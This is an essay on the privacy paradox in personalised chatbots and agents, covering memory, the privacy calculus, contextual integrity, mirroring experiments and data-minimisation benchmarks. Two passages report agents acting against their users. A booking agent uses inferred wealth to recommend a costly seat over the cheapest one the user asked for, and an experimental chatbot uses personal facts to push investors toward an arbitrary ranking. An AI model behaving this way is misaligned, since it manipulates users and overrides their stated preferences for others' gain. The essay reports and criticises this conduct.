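# The privacy paradox in personalised conversational agents

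## What personalised chatbots do, and what is meant by a privacy paradox

A personalised conversational agent is a chatbot or assistant that changes what it says or does according to information about the particular user. Examples include ChatGPT with its memory switched on and newer personal agents that read a user's email and buy things for them. The information can be as trivial as a preferred length of answer or as sensitive as an illness, a religion or a salary. Privacy researchers have asked for more than two decades why people who say they mind disclosing such information so often disclose it anyway. They call this the privacy paradox, although writers use "paradox" for at least three different claims.

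The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A user's taste for Thai food counts once a service links it to their account. The GDPR lets companies process "special categories" of personal data only under narrow conditions: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identifies someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. "Sensitive data" usually has a wider meaning and covers any personal data whose exposure can do particular harm, including income and bank details, which are not on the GDPR's list. Inferences about a person can also be personal data. California's privacy statute expressly treats inferences that a company uses to profile a consumer as personal information, as Loomba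 and Leong (2026) note in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a briefing from the American law firm ZwillGen.

### How a chatbot comes to know its user

The underlying language model is normally the same for everyone. Loomba and Leong explain that chatting with it almost never changes its parameters, the billions of numbers that training produced. The context, which is the text the application sends to the model with each new message, differs from user to user. Most personalisation consists of choosing what to include in it.

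Users can do some of the personalising themselves by writing custom instructions, a standing note about what the chatbot should know and how it should respond, such as "I teach chemistry to fifteen-year-olds, keep it short". *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots, calls this kind of user-chosen setting customisation. It contrasts customisation with adaptation, which the system starts by itself, as when a robot lowers its voice in a noisy room. Customisation is fairly transparent because the user chose the setting, but it takes effort and disadvantages people without the time or confidence to adjust settings. Adaptation spares users that effort and need not involve a lasting profile of them.

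Memory is information about a user that a service keeps from earlier conversations and gives to the model in later ones. ChatGPT can now build a detailed, lasting record of a user who has never asked it to remember anything. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement from June 2026, describes how this developed. The first version, in April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes a summary of the user without being asked. The 2026 version relies much more heavily on that process and updates the summary over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" is later put in the past tense.

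In an invented example, Maria asks a chatbot in March to draft a message to her manager, asking to start work at noon on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays because she has dialysis on those mornings. After the chatbot drafts it, a background process reads the conversation and stores the line "Has dialysis Mon, Wed, Fri mornings". In June, Maria opens a new chat and types only "Plan me five days in Lisbon". The application searches its stored notes, retrieves the dialysis line as relevant and sends it to the model with her request. The chatbot plans a trip that leaves those mornings free and advises her to book sessions at a clinic in Lisbon before she buys her flights. This plan is much more useful to her than a generic itinerary, but it depends on a health record that she did not ask anyone to keep, and it would reveal her condition to a colleague reading over her shoulder.

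OpenAI's own demonstrations follow the same pattern with less sensitive facts. In one, a user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore, and the answer avoids crowded food halls on the first night because the user dislikes "cramped solo seating". The request didn't mention seating or eating alone. OpenAI judges its memory on whether it carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current. These criteria all measure usefulness, so a system could do well on them and still bring up something the user would rather it didn't, although users can tell ChatGPT to avoid a topic.

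Stored notes can also be wrong. Applications find relevant notes partly by using embeddings, numerical representations that place texts with similar meanings close together. They also have to identify whom a remark was about. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. A system that draws inferences too readily records that the user is no longer allergic and uses this in later recommendations.

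Connected accounts give a chatbot many more facts about its user. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, personalisation can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and the content of connected apps such as Gmail. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an agent can get a fact about its user. It can look up a database field such as income or employer, call a profile tool that returns stored attributes, or infer the fact from an inbox, where a quarterly portfolio statement can reveal wealth that no field records. Users are least likely to have thought about the inbox when they connect an account, because few people remember what is in several thousand old emails.

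ChatGPT can also send users' information to other services. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that when ChatGPT uses a connected app, it may share relevant parts of the conversation and, where permitted, existing memories with that app. ChatGPT can also use memories to word a web search, so a dietary restriction mentioned last year may appear in tonight's search for a restaurant.

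Training on a user's data is different from memory, though people often confuse the two. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. This training pools text from many people to build a better general model. The chatbot did not get the information about Maria's dialysis this way, and switching the setting off would not remove it from the chatbot's memory. Data from connected Google accounts gets more protection. OpenAI says it does not train its general models on such data, except for conversations that a user submits as feedback, material that a user pastes or uploads, and anything that appears in ChatGPT's response. The last exception looks wide, since an answer to a question about an email will usually repeat part of the email. With the improvement setting off, though, OpenAI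 does not train on the app data even if it appears in a response.

A different approach is to train a model for one person on that person's data. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, imagined this as many branches of a single model, each learning from one user's feedback. They distinguished value personalisation (the model adapts to the user's ideology or values), preference personalisation (it adapts its style, such as length or formality) and knowledge personalisation (it retains and uses facts about the user). ChatGPT did none of this when they wrote. Knowledge personalisation has since become very widespread, mostly through notes placed in the model's context, without individual training.

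A company can delete notes much more easily than something a model learned in training, because notes usually sit in a searchable store much like an ordinary customer database. Deleting is still laborious. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. Disconnecting Gmail deletes neither. Turning Memory off keeps past chats, and if the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may build new memories from them. OpenAI says the summary that users can inspect does not contain everything the system may draw on, which is why independent audits of stored memories are valuable.

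### Personal agents in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two large companies began selling or giving away agents that depend on this kind of access. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 it made them available to subscribers paying $20 and in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, according to the Fortune article *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without being asked, depending on which accounts the user has let them access.

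Meta's rival agent, Muse, became available on September 8. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) likens it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a user's email, calendar or health information on command. Both agents can access logins, among other things, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in about six weeks, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026).

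Only some of the people who adopted Meta's Muse use it regularly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that a quarter of them used it daily and that shopping was the most common use, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. According to internal figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week a few weeks after the launch. Even by the lower figure, millions of people have an agent whose usefulness depends on reading their private accounts, but the figure doesn't show how many of them connected an inbox or what they thought they were agreeing to.

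### Three claims that share a name

The privacy paradox proper is the claim that people state a high level of privacy concern, usually in a questionnaire, and then disclose personal information as though they had little. In a well-known study, *The Privacy Paradox* (2007), Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne asked students which personal details they would be willing to give a company. Some weeks later, they had a market researcher ask the same students for those details, and the students disclosed considerably more than they had said they would.

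The personalisation–privacy paradox is that people want a tailored service but would rather not supply the data that tailoring uses. The standard treatment is Naveen Awad and M. S. Krishnan's *The Personalization Privacy Paradox* (2006), a survey of about 400 online consumers. Those who cared most about transparency, meaning the chance to see what a firm held on them and how it would use it, were the least willing to be profiled for personalisation. A firm can therefore spend money on transparency features and find that the customers who value them still refuse profiling. Awad and Krishnan suggested that firms concentrate on willing customers and accept that a privacy-sensitive minority would stay out.

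Awad and Krishnan were writing about sellers, from whom a shopper can withhold information. With a personal agent, as Priyanshu and colleagues put it, "the user has already handed everything to their delegate". The reluctance may still be there, but the user has to act on it when connecting the account and has few natural occasions to do so afterwards.

A system also cannot tailor its answers without data. An assistant can plan a holiday around a user's dialysis only if it knows about the dialysis. This is a technical trade-off between privacy and personalisation, though writers sometimes call it a paradox too. How much personalisation a user loses by withholding data is an empirical question, since the tenth fact about a user may improve the answers much less than the first did.

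Confusing these claims leads to bad inferences. A test in which a model gives better answers after reading a user's profile is evidence about the trade-off, but not about whether users accept it. A survey in which people want both tailoring and privacy shows that their wants conflict, but not that they act inconsistently. Such conflicts are ordinary, since most people also want both good public services and low taxes. Only a comparison of what people say about privacy with what the same people then disclose is evidence about the privacy paradox itself, and even that comparison can mislead.

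### The privacy calculus

The usual explanation for why people disclose information despite privacy concerns is that they weigh the benefits against the risks. Mary Culnan and Pamela Armstrong described this "privacy calculus" in a 1999 study of consumers and direct marketing. They found that privacy concern no longer distinguished willing consumers from unwilling ones once people had been assured that the company followed fair procedures. Tamara Dinev and Paul Hart extended the idea in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions* (2006). In their survey, trust in the internet and personal interest in what a site offered could together outweigh the perceived risk of disclosing.

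These authors measured attitudes on questionnaire scales and did not ask anyone to do sums. But the theory has a natural form as a rule. A person discloses a fact when

$$B > \sum_i p_i L_i$$

where $B$ is the benefit the person expects, $p_i$ is the probability of a particular harm $i$, and $L_i$ is the loss if that harm happens. Suppose that telling a chatbot about an illness brings a benefit worth 5, and that there is a 30% chance of a leak that would cost the person 10. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Since 5 is more than 3, the person discloses. Add a second possible harm, say a 10% chance that an employer finds out, at a loss of 30, and the expected loss rises by 3 to 6. Now the person keeps quiet.

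On this account, a person can worry about privacy and still disclose information without contradiction. In the simple case, the expected loss of 3 is real, and the person would be right to report it in a survey, but it is smaller than the gain of 5. A researcher can't predict from a high concern score that someone will withhold information without also knowing what that person stood to gain.

The rule is hard to apply to personal agents, because users cannot easily estimate any of its terms. The benefit is uncertain. In a test by Priyanshu and colleagues, an agent with no information about the user answered a request for the most affordable flight to Chicago with a $91 ticket. With access to emails about the user's finances, it recommended a $601 business-class seat, although the cheaper ticket was still available. The extra data made the service worse by the user's own standard. The probabilities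 are no easier to estimate, because they depend on retention rules, on what data each connected app receives, and on future events.

Several disclosures can together do more harm than good even when each passes the test on its own. Suppose Maria never mentions dialysis, but tells the chatbot in one conversation that she is busy on Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings, and in another asks for recipes low in potassium. Each disclosure brings her a benefit of 2 at an expected loss of 1, so each passes. But the two facts together suggest kidney disease, and if there is a 30% chance that this inference causes her a loss of 20, it adds an expected loss of 6. The total expected loss is then 8, against a total benefit of 4. The rule gives the right answer only if, when she asks for the recipes, she considers what is already in the record and what somebody could infer from the combination. If the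 chatbot updates its memory in the background, she may have little idea what the record contains.

So the privacy calculus can accurately describe how people decide and still lead them to outcomes they would reject. Researchers use surveys to test whether the description is accurate, but experiments in which people must accept or refuse real offers are more telling.

### Solove and Nissenbaum

The American legal scholar Daniel Solove thinks the puzzle rests on a mistake. In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), he argues that the behaviour in these studies consists of decisions about risk in particular settings, while the attitudes concern how much people value privacy in general. Inferring how much people value privacy from those decisions generalises far beyond the evidence. Maria's message to her manager shows that she judged one disclosure worthwhile, but not that she places a low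 value on medical privacy.

If Solove is right, people's behaviour does not show that they care little about privacy. Some commentators think it does, because they take behaviour as the true measure of preference, and they conclude that regulation would protect something nobody much wants. Solove adds that individuals cannot realistically manage their privacy across hundreds of services, however much they value it, and that the law should therefore regulate how companies build their systems and rely less on users' choices.

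Solove's objection is persuasive against studies that compare a general question ("How concerned are you about your privacy online?") with a single act of disclosure. It is weaker where the question and the act match. Norberg, Horne and Horne asked students about specific details, then requested those same details, and still found a gap between the students' answers and what they disclosed. The difference between the general and the particular doesn't explain that gap. But the gap doesn't necessarily show how much the students valued privacy, because they may have predicted their own behaviour poorly or been swayed by being asked in person.

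Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004 and developed in *Privacy in Context* (2010), defines privacy as information flowing in the way its context warrants. Most of the paradox literature instead treats privacy as a quantity that people keep by staying silent and lose by disclosing. Describing a flow requires naming the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or for payment. Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. It is therefore consistent for a patient to tell a doctor everything but be appalled to find the notes with an employer.

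This theory fits chatbots better than the quantity view does, because memory exists to carry information from one conversation into another. Maria gave the chatbot her dialysis schedule so that it could word a message. Using the schedule to plan her holiday is a new flow, one she would probably welcome. If the chatbot passed the same line to a restaurant-booking app along with her request for a table, the recipient would have changed, and she might well object, even though she had typed nothing more. Priyanshu and colleagues apply the theory to their flight-booking agent, arguing that users share their emails to get help, and that an agent breaks the norms under which they shared them if it infers their wealth from those emails and steers them to more expensive options.

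Norms take time to form. Patients and doctors have had centuries to settle what a doctor may repeat. Muse has been available only since September, and people use the same chat window for office tasks, travel plans, shopping and confidences, often within an hour. A user asked whether a particular flow of information is appropriate there may have no settled norm to judge by.

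## Why an agent that resembles its user needs sensitive data

A designer who wants people to like a chatbot or follow its advice can try to make it resemble each user. The chatbot might be talkative with talkative people, cautious with cautious people, and familiar with the festivals each user celebrates. This kind of personalisation, in which the agent takes on the user's background, personality or values, is called mirroring. When ChatGPT planned a holiday around Maria's dialysis, it was not mirroring her, because it used a fact about her without becoming more like her.

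The argument that mirroring conflicts with privacy has four premises:

1. People respond better to an agent that is like them.
2. To make an agent like a particular person, a service has to know the traits it is matching.
3. The traits that matter (values, personality, ethnicity, religion, health) are sensitive or reveal sensitive facts.
4. Each trait added to a record makes the person easier to identify and to harm.

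If all four claims are true, a service can get the benefit of mirroring only by putting its users at more risk. The claim that people respond better to an agent like themselves has the least support from experiments with chatbots, though it sounds the most like common sense.

### Similarity-attraction, from people to computers

People tend to respond more warmly to those who resemble them, a tendency psychologists call similarity-attraction. In the 1960s, the psychologist Donn Byrne showed students an attitude questionnaire that a stranger had supposedly filled in. The more answers matched a student's own, the more the student expected to like the stranger.

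In a 1995 experiment, Clifford Nass of Stanford University and his colleagues gave a computer either dominant wording, with confident assertions, or submissive wording, with suggestions and questions. Participants preferred the computer whose manner was closer to their own. According to the review of this work in *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026), Nass and Kwan Min Lee later found that extroverted people preferred an extroverted synthetic voice, but the effect was weaker in text. The text result is more relevant to chatbots that people mostly type to. Katherine Isbister and Nass got the opposite result with an on-screen character, as people tended to prefer one whose personality complemented theirs.

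Findings since then are still mixed. In studies that Rahman and Desai review, customers were more engaged and more willing to buy when a service chatbot's extraversion matched their own, but matching a health assistant's whole personality profile to the user's had no significant benefit. Another team matched three traits in an advice chatbot and found significant effects mainly for extraversion. Gnewuch and colleagues found that people disclosed more personal information to an agent that was about as assertive as they were. If that holds generally, mirroring also increases how much data a service collects.

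### Personality in a travel planner

Rahman and Desai gave 150 American adults up to ten minutes to plan a day in New York with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wrote three versions of the chatbot, one low, one medium and one high on all of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Each participant used one version, then rated its intelligence, likeability and human-likeness, and said how much they trusted and enjoyed it and whether they would adopt it.

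Nobody got a deliberately matched chatbot. Participants took a 20-item personality test beforehand, and the researchers later calculated how close each person was to the version they had met:

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{5}(P_i - C_i)^2}}{\sqrt{80}}$$

Here $P_i$ is the person's score on trait $i$, from 1 to 5, and $C_i$ is the chatbot's setting, which is 1, 3 or 5. The largest possible distance is $\sqrt{80}$, so the result runs from 0 (opposites) to 1 (identical). Someone who scores 4 on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and 3 on the other two traits has an alignment of 0.81 with the medium chatbot, 0.63 with the high one and 0.34 with the low one.

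People who were more closely aligned with their chatbot rated it higher on all six measures, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30. But alignment depended heavily on which version a person used, and was typically about 0.72 for the medium version, 0.54 for the high one and 0.30 for the low one. The medium version also got the best average ratings, perhaps because it was neither curt nor gushing. After Rahman and Desai controlled for version, alignment explained little more of the variation in ratings. The clearest remaining effect was on trust, where alignment explained an extra 2.5% of the variation, a result on the edge of statistical significance. They suggest that a larger sample might detect more.

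Ratings also depend on the person giving them. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) found that more agreeable users of an experimental chatbot rated their conversations higher. Among people who used the high version of the travel planner, the more agreeable ones matched it better, but they might have rated any chatbot higher.

The travel planner results suggest a simple alternative to mirroring that requires no information about users. A company could give everyone an agent with the medium personality, which did better than the low one on all six measures and better than the high one on intelligence and likeability.

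### Talking like the user and talking about the user

A later experiment did assign people to matched chatbots, and it kept matched style separate from the use of personal facts. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with a chatbot running on GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose them so that no order was clearly right. The software picked one of the six possible orders in advance, regardless of the participant's view, and the chatbot argued for it.

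For half the participants, the chatbot matched its style to their Big Five scores by changing its tone, punctuation, hedging and reply length. An extravert might get exclamation marks and emojis. The chatbot also used personal context for half the participants, independently of whether it matched their style. With personal context, it had information about their values, and every reply had to tie the argument to a concrete fact about the person's life, such as their job, income band or where they lived. The evidence about the companies was the same in every version.

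| Average outcome | Style not matched | Style matched | Context not used | Context used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Movement towards the chatbot's order (at most 4) | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influenced (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Likeability (1 to 5) | 4.08 | 4.11 | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Trust in its performance (0 to 7) | 5.32 | 5.33 | 5.25 | 5.41 |

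Participants noticed the matched style, scoring the chatbot 5.23 out of 7 for communicating in a way that suited them, against 4.72 without matching. But they did not like or trust it more, or think it more intelligent. More of them changed their ranking, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested, and on average people moved no further towards the chatbot's order. The conversations lasted at most ten minutes, so a matched style could still matter over months of use.

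Personal context made people more likely to change their ranking, by 24 percentage points, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the chatbot's order. But their ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company shifted no more with context than without it. They reported feeling more influenced, but did not rate the advice as more correct or the chatbot as more trustworthy.

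This shift towards the chatbot's ranking is hard to count as a benefit to users. The chatbot's order was arbitrary, so the people who moved towards it did not end up with a better ranking. Whoever chooses the recommendation gains. The result also does not support the claim that resemblance helps, because the chatbot had only talked about people's lives and had not become more like them. But it does give companies a commercial reason to want personal data even if mirroring fails.

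Both experiments tested resemblance in personality, not in ethnicity, religion or values, so they don't show whether people respond better to a chatbot that resembles them in those other ways.

### What a service has to know

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, describe personalisation as a change in what the model's next word depends on. An ordinary language model gives each possible next word $w_t$ a probability that depends on the words so far, $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$. For a personalised model, the probability also depends on the user, $U_i$:

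$$p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, U_i)$$

If $U_i$ is empty, two people who type the same words get answers from the same distribution, so the answers cannot reflect a trait that only one person has. For a service to mirror a trait, $U_i$ must contain that trait or information that lets the model infer it.

An agent can match a user's manner without sensitive data. The conversation so far shows whether someone writes briefly or at length, and a model can reply in the same way without keeping a record. A service can also let people choose from a menu of ready-made personalities, which Kirk and colleagues compare to buying a suit off the peg. The service then learns which personality a user chose, but not why. Neither method does much to match a user's values or background, since a chatbot can't tell, for example, which customs matter at someone's wedding from the length of her sentences.

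The simplest way to learn a user's traits is to ask. Participants in the stock experiment completed a personality test, a survey of their values and a set of demographic questions. But Papangelis and colleagues obtained personality scores in ordinary use without a questionnaire. Their chatbot offered to tell users a story about a party. During the story, it said that it loved parties and asked whether the user did too. Later, it asked whether the user would have checked on a guest who looked sad. Of the 760 people offered the story, 70% accepted. In a pilot with 96 people who also took a standard test, answers to the story's questions accounted for 67% of the variation in extraversion scores and 32% of the variation in agreeableness. The researchers wanted to understand user ratings and did not match the chatbot's personality to anyone's. A company that wanted to do so could use the same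 story, and few users would suspect that it was a personality test.

Other designs build up a profile continuously. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of a million real conversations with language models to design a profile template with 11 categories and more than 300 subcategories. The fields include ethnicity, income, medical history, chronic diseases, food allergies, body type and values. The agent updates the profile after each message. When the user makes a request, the agent checks whether the profile holds the preference it needs and, if not, asks for it. Someone who wants a restaurant might be asked about allergies.

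This is a research prototype, and no user has to fill in 300 fields. But its training encourages a full record, because its designers rewarded the agent for inferences that were complete, informative, consistent and not made up. None of those criteria discourages recording a chronic disease, even if no request has made it relevant.

### Values from casual talk

Values are harder to collect than allergies because few people state them. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether a model could infer them from small talk. Twenty people chatted with a bot called Day for several weeks, sending an average of about 159 messages each. Day's instructions were to talk as if to a good friend, with no mention of values. A model then used the transcripts to predict each person's answers to a standard 57-question values survey. The predicted scores for 19 values, such as achievement,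 humility and tradition, agreed moderately with the scores from the participants' own answers.

The reasoning behind these scores was sometimes impressive. One participant had never discussed national security with Day. The model inferred from his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school that he cared about his country's stability, and it gave the same score he had given himself. Another participant had rated national security 5 out of 6, but the model gave him a 2 because the subject had never come up. When he read the model's explanation, he began to think the model might be right.

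Yun and colleagues also had a model answer personal questions in each participant's place, such as what they wanted to do with their life. Participants rated how much the answers were "like me" on a scale from 1 to 6. Answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, those based on their survey scores 4.62, and those based on random values 3.70. With only 20 people, the gap between chats and survey means little, but casual conversation clearly gave the model enough information to imitate people recognisably. Not all participants welcomed the imitation. One Italian speaker found its version of her slang fake, and another participant said the answers sounded like her but not like a person.

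### How sensitive the traits are

Some of the traits an agent mirrors are more sensitive than others. The GDPR treats data about ethnicity, religion and health as special categories, but not personality scores. Many people would willingly tell a stranger that they are extroverts.

Values fall in between because a value score can reveal a belief. Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist whose survey Yun and colleagues used, defines the value of tradition as preserving the customs of one's family, culture or religion. A very high score is therefore a weak clue to religious belief, since someone can value family or cultural customs without being religious. European law can cover such clues. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that data can belong to the special categories even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. The case concerned the publication of the names of officials'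 partners, which can reveal sexual orientation.

Mistaken inferences can do harm too. Kirk and colleagues (2023) criticise a system that built numerical profiles of people's values from their remarks. It treated "I miss my mum" as a sign of benevolence, and a parent's remark about making a daughter sleep in her own bed as a sign of valuing power and conformity. People can't easily correct such a score if they don't know it exists.

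Designers may also collect sensitive traits for which they have little use. In the stock experiment, the chatbot's instructions specified how to use most facts in the user's profile. Income and household set the stakes in one comparison, for example, and age and location set the time horizon in another. The profile also included ethnicity and gender, but only the closing replies, which drew on the whole profile, were meant to use them. Rahman and colleagues switched all the fields on together, so their results don't show which ones changed people's minds. It is quite possible that occupation and income caused most of the effect.

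### How a few ordinary facts identify someone

Suppose a profile leaks without a name, and the person who finds it knows only that its owner lives in a city of 1,000,000 people. The figures below are invented, and the traits are assumed to be independent, so knowing one gives no information about another.

| Fact in the profile | Share of people who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
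| One of 16 equal age bands | 1 in 16 | 31,250 |
| Occupation | 1 in 200 | about 156 |
| Health condition | 1 in 50 | about 3 |

The expected number of people left is the population multiplied by each of the shares:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{16} \times \frac{1}{200} \times \frac{1}{50} \approx 3.1$$

None of these facts would identify anyone on its own. The health condition, for example, fits 20,000 people. A rarer trait narrows the set of possible people more, so the occupation narrows it a hundred times as much as sex does.

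Real traits are seldom independent, which can make a person easier or harder to identify. If 90% of the people in that occupation are women, about 281 women and 31 men in the age band do the job. Adding the health condition reduces the expected number to between five and six women and fewer than one man. A man who fits the profile is more likely than not the only one in the city. When traits overlap, however, each one reveals less. If a profile records that someone is retired, adding the age band narrows the field by much less than a factor of 16. The template by Zhang and colleagues has fields for occupation and marital status in two places each, so its 300 subcategories provide far fewer than 300 separate clues.

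Real populations give similar results. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that a five-digit postcode, sex and full date of birth could single out 87% of people in the United States. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got 63%. A date of birth is much more precise than an age band, and a chatbot may well learn it from a remark about a birthday.

After narrowing the candidates to three, the finder still needs a second source, such as a staff directory or personal acquaintance, to identify the person. Yun and colleagues recruited participants through personal and professional networks, and the participants consented to the study. Their names were replaced with codes, but the published table gives each person's gender, cultural identity and occupation or field of study, so a friend of a participant might well recognise the row.

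A chatbot company usually doesn't need this arithmetic to identify someone, because the account already carries a name or a payment card. An extra trait then matters because of how somebody could use it. An employer who learned of an illness could pass over a candidate, and a seller who learned of a high income could steer a customer to a more expensive flight. So the claim that each added trait increases the danger holds up fairly well, as long as the trait adds new information, which a tenth clue that someone is retired barely does.

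### Kirk and colleagues on benefits and risks

Kirk and colleagues give the fullest early account of what people stand to gain and lose from personalisation in a 2024 paper, which revises their 2023 taxonomy. They list five benefits to the individual: efficiency, usefulness, respect for values, autonomy, and empathy and companionship. The six risks to the individual are effort, dependency, reinforcement of bias, profiling, anthropomorphism (treating the system as though it were human) and loss of privacy. For society, they expect better access for people whom current models serve badly, wider representation, more participation and higher productivity. The risks to society are unequal access, polarisation, malicious use, lost jobs and environmental costs. They don't rank the benefits or risks by likelihood or severity.

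Many of the benefits and risks come from the same feature. An especially useful agent may make people dependent on it. One that seems to understand its user's feelings may win her trust and lead her to confide more in it, which adds to the data it holds about her. Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue that the risk to privacy "underpins all of the potential impacts" of personalised models, because personalisation requires user data. They leave open how much data it needs.

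They also give a better reason for matching values and background than the hope that people will like the agent more. An agent that does not adapt to its user still reflects somebody's preferences. Companies typically trained early chatbots on feedback from fewer than 100 paid workers, and for one OpenAI system, five contractors supplied half of the data. When someone asked that system what a wedding looks like, it prioritised Western and American customs. A couple planning a Hindu wedding would get more help from a model that knew their background, however they felt about its personality. This argument doesn't depend on similarity-attraction, so the poor results for matched style don't weaken it. But the model would need to know something about the couple's religion.

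### Stating a preference without giving the reason

People can often get what they want from a chatbot without revealing the trait behind it. Maria could ask for a holiday with three free mornings a week without mentioning her kidneys. An investor could say "I need this money in five years and can't afford to lose much of it", which would give a chatbot most of what it could usefully infer from her age, income and household. Kirk and colleagues draw a related distinction between preferences that users state and traits that a system infers, and think profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when the system infers.

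An example that Zhang and colleagues reproduce from a public test set shows how little personal information a model may need. A retired postal worker chats about woodworking and stamp collecting, and mentions that he can't stand online courses. The test question then asks the model to recommend a course in data analytics. To answer well, the model needs only his preference for a classroom and could discard his age, former job and hobbies.

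This reply weakens the argument a good deal, but it has limits. Some preferences reveal the trait. A request for halal restaurants strongly suggests a religion, just as Maria's recipes and busy mornings suggested kidney disease. Stating preferences also takes work, and users have to know what they want before they see an answer. Kirk and colleagues worry that this work would fall most heavily on minorities, whose needs differ most from the defaults. Knowing a trait also helps in cases the user hasn't thought to mention. A model that has a user's religion on record can allow for fasting when it plans a trip during Ramadan, but with only her preference for halal restaurants, it may book her a lunchtime food tour.

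An agent needs more sensitive data to mirror a user's background than to mirror her manner. She can ask for a brisk chatbot and reveal almost nothing about herself, but if she wants a companion that shares her faith, she has to tell it what her faith is.

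## How much personal data good personalisation needs

Many designers assume that a chatbot serves its user better the more it knows about them. *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), for example, treats a trade-off between privacy and usefulness as inherent in personalisation, since more personal data may improve performance. The claim that greater personalisation *requires* more sensitive data is stronger, and it is false if a service can get the same improvement from fewer facts or by making better use of those it already has. Researchers can test this by giving a model different amounts of a person's history and comparing the results.

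### How benchmarks score personalisation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Many personalisation researchers use one called LaMP, which is built from things real people wrote or chose, such as product ratings, film tags, news headlines and tweets. The model gets some of a person's earlier items and has to predict or write a later one. For a star rating, the score depends on how far the prediction is from the person's real rating. Headlines are usually scored with ROUGE, which measures how many words the model's text shares with the person's. Suppose a journalist wrote "How to grow tomatoes on a balcony" and the model writes "Growing tomatoes on a small balcony". The two share four words, out of six in the model's version and seven in the original, so the ROUGE-1 score is the harmonic mean of 4/6 and 4/7, or about 0.62.

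A long answer has no single correct text, so on LaMP-QA another language model grades whether the answer covers what matters to the user. PersonalLLM replaces users with reward models, which are programs that predict how people would rate a reply. *PersonaFactor* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses all three benchmarks, and users don't rate the answers in any of them.

The histories in these benchmarks also contain little sensitive information. Researchers can use them to measure how the amount of data affects the score, but not whether good personalisation requires knowing someone's religion or illness.

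### What the first few records add

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, measured how LaMP scores change with the number of past records a model is given. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, on six LaMP tasks and gave it up to ten of the most relevant records for each request.

| Records supplied | Combined quality index | Extra tokens | Results worse than with no records |
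|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.15 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 97.56 | 200 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.45 | 560 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.71 | 918 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.93 | 1,755 | 31.7% |

The first record gives 55% of the improvement gained from five, and the first three give 90%. Results are worse with ten records than with three. At best, personal history raises the index by less than three points, and it makes the result worse for nearly a quarter of requests.

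Much of that improvement also didn't depend on the records being the user's own. Liu and colleagues replaced users' records with strangers' records, matched for subject, length and relevance to the request. The quality index, which they set at 100 for the user's own records, fell only to 99.1. A more sensitive measure was the average log-probability that the model gave to each token of the user's real text. The user's own records raised it by 0.041 and the strangers' records by 0.024, more than half as much. An old headline presumably helps a model partly by showing it what a headline should look like, whoever wrote it.

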